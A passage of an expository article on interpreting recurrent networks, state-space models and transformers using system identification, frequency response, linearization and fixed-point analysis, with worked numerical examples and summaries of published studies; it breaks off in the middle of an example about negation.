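# System Identification and Frequency Response as Tools for Interpreting Sequence Models

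## What do system identification and frequency response measure?

System identification means building a model of a system from records of its inputs and outputs. An engineer applies a known input, records the output, and looks for equations that would have produced the same record. One description this can produce is the frequency response, which gives how much the system enlarges or shrinks a sine wave of each frequency and how far it shifts the wave in time. The methods developed in electrical and control engineering. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, date the identification of linear systems from the late 1950s, and their examples of systems worth modelling include aircraft, power amplifiers, distillation columns and the human brain.

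A sequence model is a computer model that takes in a series of items in order and produces outputs as it goes. Language models are the best-known kind, and their items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model needs some trace of earlier tokens to finish a sentence sensibly. So we can ask about it, as engineers have long asked about circuits and machines, how long the effect of a brief disturbance lasts and what shape it takes.

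### The state equations and what follows from them

Write x_t for the input at step t and y_t for the output. Between them stands the state h_t, the numbers that a system carries forward and that, with future inputs, fix its future outputs. For a thrown ball, position and velocity will do. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) describes the state as containing everything about the past that matters for the future, so that earlier inputs reach later outputs only through it. Most of the classical theory concerns systems that obey two short equations:

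h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t

y_t = C h_t

The new state is the matrix A times the old state plus B times the input, and C maps the new state to the output. Textbooks often add a term D x_t to the output, which bypasses the state and so doesn't depend on earlier inputs.

Such a system is linear because its equations contain only addition and multiplication by fixed matrices. This means that superposition holds: if the system starts from a zero state, its output for the sum of two input sequences is the sum of its outputs for each, and doubling an input doubles the output. The system is also time-invariant. Since A, B and C stay the same, an input that arrives ten steps later causes the same output ten steps later. Engineers call a system with both properties linear time-invariant (LTI). If the matrices change from step to step, superposition still holds, but the response can depend on when the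 input arrives, and the system is called linear time-varying (LTV).

Substituting the state equation into itself again and again, from a zero start, gives the output in terms of the inputs alone:

y_t = C B x_t + C A B x_(t−1) + C A² B x_(t−2) + …

The output is a convolution, a sum in which each past input has a weight that depends only on its age. The weights, g_k = C A^k B, are the impulse response, because a single input of 1 followed by zeros produces g_0, g_1, g_2 and so on. *State-Free Inference of State-Space Models* (Parnichkun, Massaroli and colleagues, 2024) has the input act on the state one step later, so its formula has A^(k−1) instead of A^k, with no other substantive difference. The step response, the output after an input changes and stays changed, is the running total g_0 + g_1 + … + g_k.

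Powers of a matrix are hard to picture, except along its eigenvectors. An eigenmode is a direction in state space along which the system only scales or rotates, at a rate set by an eigenvalue λ: after k steps the component in that direction has changed by a factor λ^k. If A has a full set of eigenvectors, the impulse response is a sum of such terms,

g_k = r_1 λ_1^k + r_2 λ_2^k + … + r_n λ_n^k,

where each r combines how strongly the input excites that mode with how strongly the mode shows in the output. A positive real eigenvalue below 1 gives a smooth decay. A pair of complex eigenvalues gives an oscillation, which dies away if their magnitude is below 1. The time constant of a mode is the number of steps in which it decays to 1/e, about 37%, of its size. Solving |λ|^τ = 1/e gives τ = −1/ln|λ|.

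The transfer function comes from the same convolution. Suppose the input is x_t = z^t for some complex number z, and that it has been running long enough for any effect of the starting state to die out. The input of age k is z^(t−k), so the whole sum is z^t multiplied by a number that does not depend on t:

H(z) = g_0 + g_1 z^(−1) + g_2 z^(−2) + … = C (I − A z^(−1))^(−1) B

An LTI system therefore multiplies an input of the form z^t by H(z). The sum defining H(z) converges when |z| is greater than the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue. Setting z = e^(iω) gives the frequency response, with ω in radians per step. The magnitude of H is the gain, and its angle is the phase. The same gain and phase apply to a sine wave, which is a mixture of e^(iωt) and e^(−iωt).

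### One small system under a pulse, a step and a sine wave

Take a single number as the state and let

h_t = 0.9 h_(t−1) + x_t, with y_t = h_t.

At each step, the system keeps nine-tenths of its state and adds the new input. A is 0.9, B and C are 1, and the only eigenvalue of A is 0.9.

Suppose a system's output at each step is the current input plus 0.9 times the previous output. If the input is a pulse, a single 1 followed by zeros, the output is 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, so the impulse response is 0.9^k. After ten steps 35% of the pulse remains, and after twenty steps 12%. The time constant is −1/ln 0.9, or 9.49 steps. The system has a pole at 0.9, the value of z at which its transfer function becomes infinite. In *Time Constant of One Pole*, Smith (2007) obtains the same relation between pole and time constant by sampling an exponential decay, and also derives the approximation 1/(1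 − 0.9) = 10 steps, which works well when the decay takes many steps.

If the input switches to 1 and stays there, the output rises through 1, 1.9 and 2.71, following 10(1 − 0.9^(k+1)). It passes 9 with the 22nd input and settles at 10, where the one-tenth lost at each step equals the 1 added. The gain for a constant input is therefore 10.

For sine waves the transfer function gives H = 1/(1 − 0.9e^(−iω)), which is the standard formula on the reference page *One-Pole* with its two coefficients set to 1 and −0.9. The gain works out as 1/√(1.81 − 1.8 cos ω). A few values:

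| Period of the input (steps) | Gain | Phase lag | Lag in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.98 | 3° | 9.0 |
| 100 | 8.59 | 29° | 8.1 |
| 60 | 7.10 | 42° | 7.0 |
| 10 | 1.68 | 63° | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0° | 0 |

In a system that moves in whole steps, the fastest possible alternation has a period of 2. The input goes +1, −1, +1, −1, and nearly everything the state has stored cancels out.

A Bode plot graphs gain and phase against frequency, usually with logarithmic scales for frequency and gain. For this system, the gain stays near 10 at low frequencies. The curve bends downward at a period of about 60 steps, falls roughly in inverse proportion to frequency for a stretch, and levels off just above 0.5 at the highest frequencies. The phase lag starts near zero, rises to 64 degrees at a period of about 14 steps, and returns to zero.

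The frequency at which the gain curve bends depends on the length of the system's memory. A wave much slower than the memory looks nearly constant over the span that the state still holds, so it gets nearly the gain of a constant. A much faster wave has positive and negative halves within that span, and they cancel. Engineers usually place the bend at the half-power point, where the gain has dropped by a factor of √2, because power is proportional to the square of amplitude. Here that means a gain of 7.07, which the system reaches at ω = 0.105, a period of 59.6 steps. Smith's bandwidth formula in *Bandwidth of One Pole* gives the same frequency when its result is halved, since it counts frequencies on both sides of zero. The reciprocal of 0.105 is 9.5, which is the system's time constant.

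For a system with one slow mode, dividing the period at the bend in the Bode plot by 2π gives the time constant of its memory. Changing 0.9 to 0.99 raises the low-frequency shelf to 100 and moves the bend to a period of about 625 steps, for a time constant of 99.5. A system with no memory has a flat gain curve and no phase shift. With several modes, the curve may have several bends, or peaks where complex eigenvalues make the system ring, and dividing by 2π then needs more care.

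For a stable LTI system, these tests all give the same information. Successive differences of the step response recover the impulse response, giving 1, then 1.9 − 1 = 0.9, then 2.71 − 1.9 = 0.81. The frequency response is the Fourier transform of the impulse response, and the inverse transform recovers the impulse response. Parnichkun and colleagues prove the version needed for computation: if an impulse response ends within m steps, its transfer function at m evenly spaced frequencies determines it exactly. The impulse response of the 0.9 system never reaches zero, but after 100 steps less than three parts in 100,000 remain. The choice of test still matters in a laboratory, because a brief pulse carries little energy and noise can hide its effect, whereas an experimenter can run a sine wave for as long as necessary. The equivalence also depends on superposition and time invariance. In a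 nonlinear system, a large pulse, a small pulse and a sine wave can lead to three different conclusions about the system's memory.

### From records to a model

System identification reverses the order of the example by estimating an equation from recorded responses. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as choosing a form of model and a number of state variables, then setting the parameters to minimize the difference between the model's predicted output and the recorded output. This difference is usually measured as the sum of squared errors.

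How much an experimenter can learn about a system from a recording depends on the input. Suppose the experimenter holds the input of the 0.9 system at 1 and starts recording only after the system settles. Every recorded value is 10. This fits h_t = 0.9 h_(t−1) + x_t perfectly, but it fits h_t = 0.5 h_(t−1) + 5 x_t equally well, even though that system's time constant is under one and a half steps. A sine wave input is more informative because the settled response gives two numbers, a gain and a phase, for the two unknown coefficients. A system with two modes has four unknowns (two eigenvalues and two weights), so it needs a second frequency.

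A rich enough input is called persistently exciting. Sivaranjani and colleagues define this using a matrix whose columns are successive windows of the input, each k steps long. The input is persistently exciting of order k if the matrix has full row rank. This means that no fixed, nonzero weighting of k successive inputs sums to zero in every window. A constant input fails at order 2, because x_t − x_(t−1) is always zero. A single sine wave is persistently exciting only up to order 2. A long enough record of random noise meets the condition at any order an experimenter is likely to need, which is one reason experimenters like it.

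The next step is to validate the model on data that was not used to fit it. Schoukens and Ljung distinguish prediction, where the model receives the measured outputs up to the present and supplies the next one, from simulation, where it receives only the inputs and must generate the whole output. They warn that even a very simple linear model can often predict one step ahead well if the samples are close enough together in time. Suppose a poor model of the 0.9 system uses 0.8 in place of 0.9, and the input is a constant 1. Once the true output has settled at 10, the model predicts 0.8 × 10 + 1 = 9 for the next step, an error of 10%. In simulation, its output settles at 5. Simulation is the better test for studying memory, because supplying the true past outputs hides errors in how much of the past the model retains.

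If the model fails validation, the engineer goes back and changes the experiment's design, the set of candidate models or the criterion of fit. A chart in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare shows this process as a loop.

These methods treat the system as a black box, known only by its inputs and outputs. A neural network is an unusual subject for them because whoever runs it usually has its weights, the numbers set by training. For a layer that obeys the state equations, C A^k B can be calculated directly, without fitting a model. With random sampling switched off, the network also gives the same output for the same input, apart from rounding, so there is hardly any measurement noise to average away. When a linear model fits badly, the error that remains is what Schoukens and Ljung call structural model error, which arises when the chosen form of model is not rich enough to contain the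 true system.

Black-box tests are still useful when we have the equations of a large network, because the equations don't give a short description of what it does. But these tests answer different questions from calculations that use the weights. Parnichkun and colleagues give the standard proof that any invertible change of coordinates in the state leaves the transfer function unchanged, so infinitely many choices of A, B and C produce identical responses. They also note that a system with n state variables, one input and one output has n² + 2n + 1 entries in its matrices, while 2n + 1 numbers are enough to specify its transfer function. For n = 16, that is 289 entries compared with 33 numbers. An input–output test therefore cannot locate a memory in a particular unit of a network, but a calculation from the weights can. The calculation can also find modes that the test misses because the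 input does not excite them or the output does not register them.

### Linearization

Most neural networks are not linear, and the usual way to apply these tools to them is to approximate. Let the update be h_t = F(h_(t−1), x_t) for some smooth function F. Choose a state p and an input q, and consider small departures from them. To first order, Taylor's theorem gives

F(p + δh, q + δx) ≈ F(p, q) + J_h δh + J_x δx.

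J_h and J_x are Jacobians, the matrices of partial derivatives of F with respect to the state and the input. If p is a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays at q, then F(p, q) = p and the departures obey δh_t = J_h δh_(t−1) + J_x δx_t. This is an LTI system with A = J_h and B = J_x. At any other point, a constant term remains, and the state drifts away from where the approximation was good. Linearizing along a whole trajectory, with new Jacobians at each step, gives an LTV system in which each later step multiplies the effect of an early disturbance by its own J_h.

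A small change to the running example shows how much a unit's measured memory depends on the point of linearization. The update becomes h_t = tanh(0.9 h_(t−1) + x_t), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Around a state of zero with no input, the slope of tanh is 1, so the linearization is exactly the 0.9 system, with its time constant of 9.5 steps. If the input is held at 1 instead, the state settles at about 0.952, where tanh is nearly flat. The Jacobian there is 0.084, so a small disturbance loses more than nine-tenths of its size in a single step.

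The unit's response also depends on the size of the pulse. From rest, a pulse of 0.1 moves it to 0.0997, close to the linear prediction of 0.1, but a pulse of 2 moves it to 0.96, less than half the linear prediction. Schoukens and Ljung show a similar effect on the wing of a fighter aircraft, where friction and gaps in the bolted joint between the wing and a missile make the resonance frequency and damping of a twisting mode change with the strength of the shaking. A time constant for a nonlinear system should therefore be reported with the operating point and disturbance size for which it holds.

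### Recurrent networks, state-space models and transformers

Among sequence models, a recurrent neural network most closely matches the engineer's description of a system with an input and a state. The input x_t is the token's embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the token. The state h_t is a vector of unit activities, which a simple recurrent network updates by h_t = tanh(W h_(t−1) + U x_t + b), with W, U and b learned in training. Time is position in the sequence, one step per token. More complex designs, such as the long short-term memory network (LSTM), add gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the state the network keeps and how much it overwrites. The network computes these gates from the current input and its previous activity. Both designs update the state nonlinearly, so the linear state equations apply only after linearization.

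In machine learning, state-space models put the linear equations inside the network. *Technologies on Effectiveness and Efficiency* (2025), a survey of these models, traces them to control theory, where the matrices usually come from the physics of the system or from statistical estimation. In a sequence model, the matrices are learned in training. The input to a state-space layer is the stream of numbers from the layer below, the state is h_t, and time is again position in the sequence. In *State Space Models as Foundation Models*, Amo Alonso, Sieber and Zeilinger (2024) point out that control theory and machine learning both aim for a compressed representation of a sequence.

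The linearity has practical advantages. Parnichkun and colleagues describe a layer that runs as a convolution during training, when the whole sequence is available at once, and as a recurrence when the model generates text token by token. This is possible because the impulse response and the state equations are equivalent descriptions of the layer. Yu, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Frequency Bias of State Space Models*, add that training avoids a common problem in recurrent networks, where the correcting signal vanishes or explodes as it passes back through many steps. A model may contain hundreds of these linear systems, each of them LTI, but the network as a whole is not LTI because it has nonlinear functions between its layers. In selective state-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, the coefficients depend on the current input, so even a single layer is not time-invariant.

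A transformer, the design behind most large language models, takes token embeddings as input but has no state of fixed size. In attention, its central operation, the model computes a query vector at each position and compares it with a key vector from that position and, in a model that generates text, from every earlier one. It converts the match scores into positive weights that sum to 1, then uses them to compute a weighted sum of the corresponding value vectors. During generation, the stored keys and values of all past tokens are a state, because together with future tokens they determine the future outputs, but this state grows with every token. No single matrix A acts on it at every step, so there is no eigenvalue from which to calculate a time constant. The attention weights resemble an impulse response in that they give each past position's share in the present output. However, the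 model recomputes them from the content of the text, whereas an LTI system has one fixed weight for each delay.

In all these models, a token's vector also passes through a stack of layers before the model produces an output. In a transformer, each layer typically adds a correction to the vector it receives: v_(l+1) = v_l + f_l(v_l), where l is the layer number. This has the form of a state equation with l in place of t. *State-space models through the lens of ensemble control* (2026) lists control-theoretic work on residual networks (networks whose layers add corrections in this way) and on transformers that treats the pass through the layers as the state dynamics and the network's weights as the control variables.

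Tokens and layers can both serve as time steps, but they differ in ways that affect every measurement. Along the sequence, a new input arrives at each step, and a recurrent network or an LTI layer applies the same weights every time. Across layers, the token vectors enter only once, at the bottom, as a starting state. The weights usually differ from layer to layer, so a linearized stack is LTV at best, and the model's design fixes the number of steps. A decay over ten tokens therefore measures how far back in the text an influence reaches, while a decay over ten layers measures how long a disturbance survives as the model processes the same text.

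## What does linearizing a recurrent network reveal about its memory?

A recurrent network applies the same update at every token, so linearizing that update can give the length of its memory in tokens. Choosing where to linearize is hard. The single tanh unit described earlier had a time constant of 9.5 steps at rest and less than half a step with its input held at 1, and a network with hundreds of units has far more states to choose from. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2013) proposed searching for states that the update barely changes and linearizing there. Much of the later work uses or criticizes their procedure.

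### Finding fixed points and slow points

Hold the input at a constant value x*, usually zero, and define the speed of the network at a state h by

q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, x*) − h‖²

This is half the squared distance that the state moves in one update, and it is zero only at a fixed point. (Sussillo and Barak worked with networks that run in continuous time, where the state's rate of change replaces the difference.) The procedure then goes as follows:

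1. Run the trained network on ordinary inputs and save the states it visits.
2. From each of many saved states, let an optimizer adjust h to make q smaller. The network's weights stay as they are.
3. Keep the points where q reaches zero to within numerical precision, which are fixed points, and those where it falls below a chosen cutoff, which are slow points.
4. At each point, calculate the recurrent Jacobian J_h and the input Jacobian J_x.
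5. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of J_h.

The optimizer can find both stable fixed points and saddle points, which attract nearby states along some directions and repel them along others. Running the network until it settles would find only the stable fixed points.

At a slow point, the Taylor expansion keeps a small constant term, which makes the state drift. Sussillo and Barak require the linear term to be larger than both this constant and the quadratic term that linearization drops. A disturbance must therefore be big enough to outweigh the drift and small enough that the curvature of F has little effect.

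Sussillo and Barak's largest example was a network of 1,000 units trained to store three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally delivered a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse. They started the search from 600 states the network had visited and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits, and most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction. To check that the network passed by a saddle when it flipped a bit, they varied the size of the input pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the trajectory came closer to the saddle, until it crossed to the other side and settled at the stable point for the flipped bit.

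A network of 100 units was trained to output the average of the last two pulses, so it had to hold two arbitrary numbers. The search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points and only two true fixed points. Simulations of 1,000 seconds showed that states on the sheet drifted, but a trial lasted about 30 seconds, so the drift did little harm.

With the original software, researchers had to work out derivatives by hand for each type of network. The *FixedPointFinder* toolbox (Golub and Sussillo, 2018) calculates them automatically for any recurrent design, including the LSTM. To demonstrate it, Golub and Sussillo trained a 16-unit LSTM on the three-bit task and again found eight stable fixed points, with saddles between them.

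### What enters a mode and where it goes

Suppose the state sits at a fixed point, with the constant input at zero, and a single word x arrives. Its immediate effect on the state is J_x x, and each later step multiplies this by J_h. If J_h has a full set of eigenvectors, the effect k steps later is

J_h^k J_x x = λ_1^k r_1 (ℓ_1ᵀ J_x x) + … + λ_n^k r_n (ℓ_nᵀ J_x x)

Each r is a right eigenvector, a direction that J_h only scales, so J_h r = λ r. Each ℓ is a left eigenvector, which satisfies ℓᵀ J_h = λ ℓᵀ and is scaled so that ℓᵀ r = 1 within a mode. The bracket is a single number, the amount of the word's push that enters the mode, so ℓ determines what the mode stores. After k steps, a fraction λ^k of that amount remains, and it appears in the state along r.

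These can be quite different places. Take two units, u and v, with

u_t = 0.99 u_(t−1) + 0.3 v_(t−1)

v_t = 0.5 v_(t−1)

The slow mode has eigenvalue 0.99. Its right eigenvector lies entirely along u, but its left eigenvector is (1, 0.61), so a push on v also excites the mode. Ten steps after a push of 1 on v, v is 0.001 and u is 0.55. Someone who recorded only v would conclude that the network had forgotten the push. *Transient amplification in balanced neural networks* (2020) explains that left and right eigenvectors coincide only when the matrix is normal, meaning that it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors.

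With one step per token, a mode's time constant, 1/|ln|λ||, is measured in tokens. When |λ| is close to 1, a small error in the eigenvalue changes the time constant a lot. An eigenvalue of 0.999 gives about 1,000 tokens, but 0.998 gives only about 500. Because of the outer absolute value, an eigenvalue of 1.001 also gives about 1,000 tokens, even though that mode grows instead of decaying.

### Networks that classify reviews

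The best-known use of the method on language is by Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained three gated networks (the LSTM, the GRU and the update gate RNN) and a simple or "vanilla" recurrent network to classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained each design separately on three datasets: 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 reviews from Yelp, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For each combination of design and dataset, they analysed the network that did best on validation data.

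Their main example is the LSTM trained on Yelp. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in its state across 1,000 test reviews, whereas an untrained network's states spread over many more. With the input switched off, the state almost stopped moving within a few steps, wherever it started. The search for fixed points, run with zero input, returned about 500 points with q below 10⁻⁸, and other cutoffs gave similar results. (They divided the squared distance by the number of units instead of by two.)

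The points lay along a curve that ran in the direction the output layer reads. Maheswaranathan and colleagues interpret this curve as an approximate line attractor, a line of fixed points that draws in the state from the sides but lets it rest anywhere along its length. Such a line can store a continuous quantity, in this case a running balance of favourable and unfavourable words.

The eigenvalues fit this account. Nearly all the modes were stable, and only a few had eigenvalues close to 1. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two had time constants of about 100. The average Yelp review has about 175 words. Over 175 tokens, a mode with a time constant of 1,000 keeps 84% of what enters it, one with a time constant of 100 keeps 17%, and one with a time constant of 10 keeps less than one part in ten million. Only a few directions in the state can therefore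 carry much from the start of a review to its end.

The eigenvectors show what information the slowest mode stores. Maheswaranathan and colleagues calculated ℓ_1ᵀ J_x x for 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words. At fixed points all along the line, positive and negative words gave values of opposite sign, and neutral words gave values near zero. The right eigenvector r_1 pointed along the line. A word like "delicious" therefore moves the state towards one end of the line, and the state stays at its new position until the next positive or negative word.

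With few exceptions, the other networks gave the same picture. The vanilla network trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation instead.

The linear version matches the real network better over one step than over many. At each step of the test reviews, Maheswaranathan and colleagues took the true state, found the nearest fixed point and used the Jacobians at that point to calculate the next state. The result differed from the true next state by about 10% of that state's size. When they ran the linear version for many steps on its own output, the errors accumulated, the trajectories diverged, and its classification accuracy fell far below the LSTM's. A linear model that they trained directly scored only about 3% below the LSTM, so the poor accuracy was not due to a lack of power in linear models.

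Schoukens and Ljung warn about this gap between prediction and simulation, and it makes the estimate of 1,000 tokens less certain. The slowest mode loses a thousandth of its content at each step, while the linear approximation misses the next state by a tenth. That error may lie mostly in directions that decay quickly, in which case it barely affects the estimate, but a one-step test cannot confirm a time constant of 1,000 tokens. The order of magnitude and the gap between the slow modes and the rest are more reliable than the exact figure.

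### Which point, and which input?

One problem is that the procedure returns a collection of points without a rule for which one applies to a given state. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used the nearest point, a reasonable but unproven convention. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, tried to remove the ambiguity by training a second network to choose an expansion point for each state. They trained the recurrent network alongside it, with penalties that kept the linear and nonlinear versions close together. The linear version could then run through whole trials without diverging. On the three-bit task, however, the joint training changed the fixed points that the network used, so the method can produce a network that is easier to analyse but different from the one being studied.

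The Hartman–Grobman theorem, which guarantees that a nonlinear system behaves like its linearization near a fixed point, also does not cover an ideal memory. The theorem requires that no eigenvalue have magnitude exactly 1, and a perfect line attractor breaks this condition because a disturbance along the line neither grows nor decays. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the problem but add that it has not caused major difficulty in practice.

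The choice of constant input matters as much as the choice of point to linearize around. In the sentiment study, an input of zero worked because the average word embedding was almost zero, and linearizing around that average instead did not change the results. Zero would fail in Sussillo and Barak's third example, where a network of 200 units received a steady input specifying one of 51 frequencies and had to produce a sine wave at that frequency. With the correct input held on, each frequency had its own fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, and the imaginary part of the unstable eigenvalue closely matched the target frequency. Without the input, those fixed points did not exist.

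Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found a similar dependence in a 100-unit network that neuroscientists had explained with a line attractor. The network receives two sensory signals and a context cue, and it must report the sign of whichever signal the cue selects. With the sensory signals off, they found a stable fixed point near the starting states, with one slow direction leading into it. With the signals on, there were two stable fixed points, one for each answer, and an unstable one between them. Changing the selected signal moved the unstable point and so changed which answer the network would reach from a given starting state. In their account, the sensory input changes the network's dynamics, whereas a linearization at zero input treats it as a push added to fixed dynamics.

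Their replacement is a curved slow manifold, a low-dimensional surface that attracts nearby states and on which the slow motion takes place. A fifth-order polynomial in one variable reproduced the network's trajectories along this manifold with an error of about 3%. Unlike a single linearization, one such model can contain several fixed points and the routes between them.

Marraffa and colleagues also object that analysts choose the cutoff for slow points subjectively, and practice supports them. *JEDI* (2026), which infers models of neural activity from recordings, used a modified FixedPointFinder with a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁵ for a network trained on a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from motor cortex. A cutoff is meaningful only relative to how long the memory must last, so it helps to report how far the state drifts over the length of a typical input.

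### How common are line attractors?

*Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) explains that almost any tiny change to the equations of a line attractor destroys its exact line of fixed points, but leaves a slow manifold in its place. The size of the change limits how fast the state drifts and therefore how large the memory error gets. Sussillo and Barak had seen something similar when they added random noise to the weights of their averaging network. The state moved faster on the sheet of slow points, but the sheet stayed in roughly the same place, and the network's mean squared error remained below 0.01. We should therefore expect trained networks to have approximate line attractors, and the approximation does not count against the line attractor account.

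It is less clear that the same structure turns up for every task. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, trained small networks to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven kinds, such as playing music or asking about the weather. Earlier work on text classification had suggested that the state would accumulate evidence in a space with one dimension fewer than the number of classes, which here would be six. Many of their networks used fewer, often four or five. Starting from more than 25,000 visited states and using the same cutoff of 10⁻⁸, they found isolated stable points and saddles:

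| Network | Embedding and state size | Stable points | Saddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 10 | 5 | 16 |
| Vanilla | 16 | 4 | 9 |
| GRU | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| GRU | 16 | 3 | 4 |

All four networks have fewer stable points than there are kinds of request, yet their final states formed seven distinct clusters. A request is short, and the network only has to be in the right region when the request ends, so it does not need a stable point for each class.

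*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, describes the arrangement of fixed points as conserved across networks trained on the same task, even when their weights differ widely. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025) tests how much of this consistency comes from the task and how much from ordinary training. In the main task, a network had to add up whichever of two noisy signals a cue selected. Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 networks in the standard way, with ten random seeds at each of four initial weight scales, and all developed the expected pair of line attractors.

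They then trained more networks, penalizing them to the extent that a linear map could predict the earlier solution's activity from theirs. These networks also learned the task, but they held the running total in oscillating activity. Their fixed points were all unstable, and the trajectories did not settle at them. On two other tasks, including three-bit memory, the penalized networks also stored information without fixed-point attractors or slow manifolds. The tasks therefore permit other kinds of memory, but standard training is strongly biased toward the kind that fixed-point analysis detects.

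### Growth that the eigenvalues do not show

Even at the right point with the right input, eigenvalues fix only the eventual rate of decay. *Associating the Invariant Subspaces of a Non-Normal Matrix with Transient Effects* (2019) notes that they can give a qualitatively wrong picture of a matrix's small and intermediate powers when the matrix is not normal. Consider the Jacobian with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9). Both its eigenvalues are 0.9, which gives a time constant of 9.5 steps. Now disturb the second component by 1. At every step, the second component adds five times its value to the first, so after k steps the first component is 5k × 0.9^(k−1). The size of the disturbance compares as follows with that in two unconnected units that each keep nine-tenths of their value:

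| Steps | This matrix | Unconnected units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 16.4 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 19.4 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 13.5 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 3.3 | 0.015 |
| 55 | 0.93 | 0.003 |

The disturbance grows about 19-fold and takes 55 steps to fall below its original size. The same disturbance applied to the first component would shrink by a tenth per step.

This matrix has only one eigenvector direction, so the sum over modes does not apply to it. Changing the last entry from 0.9 to 0.8 gives it two, about one degree apart, and makes the cause of the growth clear. A disturbance of 1 to the second component is then the sum of two pieces, one along each eigenvector direction, that are each about 50 times as large as the disturbance and point in almost opposite directions. They nearly cancel at first, but the piece with eigenvalue 0.8 decays faster and cancels less and less of the other, so the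 total rises to 13.5 at step 6 before it decays.

*Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) gives a bound on such growth. After t steps, a disturbance can be at most κρ^t times its original size. Here ρ is the spectral radius, the largest eigenvalue magnitude, and κ is the condition number of the eigenvector matrix, which equals 1 when the eigenvectors are perpendicular and rises as they get closer to parallel. With κ = 1,000 and ρ = 0.99, a disturbance could stay above its original size for about 700 steps, although the time constant is 100 steps.

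In the extreme case, eigenvalues reveal none of a network's memory. Kerg, Goyette and colleagues (2019), in *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)*, describe a delay line, a chain in which each unit passes its value to the next and keeps nothing. All its eigenvalues are zero, yet a chain of 100 units carries a signal for 100 steps before losing it all at once. Their design deliberately uses this kind of structure and lets training adjust the chain-like connections separately from the eigenvalues.

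Ordinary training also produces non-normal networks. *Task-Parametrized Dynamics* reports non-normality in every task studied, to a degree that depended on how the weights were initialized. Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, measured a strong case in the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that updates its state for 50 internal steps to process a single image. At 3,055 fixed points, the median spectral radius was 0.15, which corresponds to a time constant of about half a step. The Jacobian's largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any disturbance in one step, had a median of 3.2 and a maximum of 74. This stretching affects only a few directions. Tests with random disturbances would have missed it, because those disturbances shrank on average to about 7% of their size.

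The same model shows that eigenvalues describe only the variables that the analyst treats as state. Besides its 4,096 unit activities, the model keeps a running record of which units have been active together, and it reads its answer from that record. The record hardly decays over the 50 steps, but Hannagan held it fixed while calculating the Jacobians. The time constant of half a step therefore describes how fast the activities settle and leaves out the record, which is the model's longest memory.

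For these reasons, a list of time constants is a poor substitute for the response itself. Calculating J_h^k J_x x for actual words and a range of k takes little more work and shows any temporary growth in the response.

### Can remember, or does remember?

A slow mode can store information only if the inputs push the state along its left eigenvector and the output depends on the state along its right eigenvector. For example, a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.999 has a time constant of 1,000 tokens, but it stores nothing if no word ever changes its state.

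Maheswaranathan and colleagues checked both conditions for the slowest mode, which gives good evidence that the network actually uses it. They did not examine the two modes with time constants near 100 tokens, so what those modes carry is still unknown. Hannagan looked for evidence that the image model uses its strong amplification and found none. If the chain of amplification organized the network's activity, units early in the chain should have peaked before later ones, but the correlation between a unit's position in the chain and the time of its peak was −0.08.

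A more direct test would delete the state's component along a mode while the network reads and measure how much accuracy drops. Varying the pulse in the three-bit task came close to this, because it linked a saddle to a change in what the network remembered.

The accuracy figures in the sentiment study also suggest how much of the networks' performance the slow mode explains. A network that only kept a running balance of positive and negative words should do about as well as a bag-of-words classifier, which adds up a weight for each word and ignores order. On IMDB that classifier scored 88.5%, ahead of all four recurrent designs. On Yelp it scored 93.4%, behind the three gated networks, which scored between 95.1% and 95.8%. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that the gated networks could handle phrases such as "not bad", which a sum of separate word effects cannot represent.

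## What happens when one word changes how a recurrent network reads the next?

A single linearization cannot explain how a sentiment network might read "not bad" correctly. If the state starts at a fixed point h* and the network reads "not" and then "bad", the linear version ends at

h* + J_h J_x x_not + J_x x_bad

The last term is the contribution of "bad", which by superposition is the same after "not" as after any other word. Giving "not" its own score doesn't help, because "not" has to make "bad" more favourable and "good" less favourable, and adding one number cannot do both.

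In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) measured how much word order matters by shuffling the words of the test reviews. The gated networks' accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, to around the level of a bag-of-words classifier. They then traced most of that drop to a few directions in the state.

### How a state can reverse the meaning of an input

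The fixed-point linearization uses the same input Jacobian, J_x at h*, for every word. In the real network, J_x depends on the state just before the word arrives. A small example shows how this can produce negation. Suppose "not" leaves a trace m in the state, equal to −2 when the next word arrives, and that m is otherwise 0. Two units read the current word x together with this trace:

u = tanh(x + m)

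v = tanh(x + m + 2)

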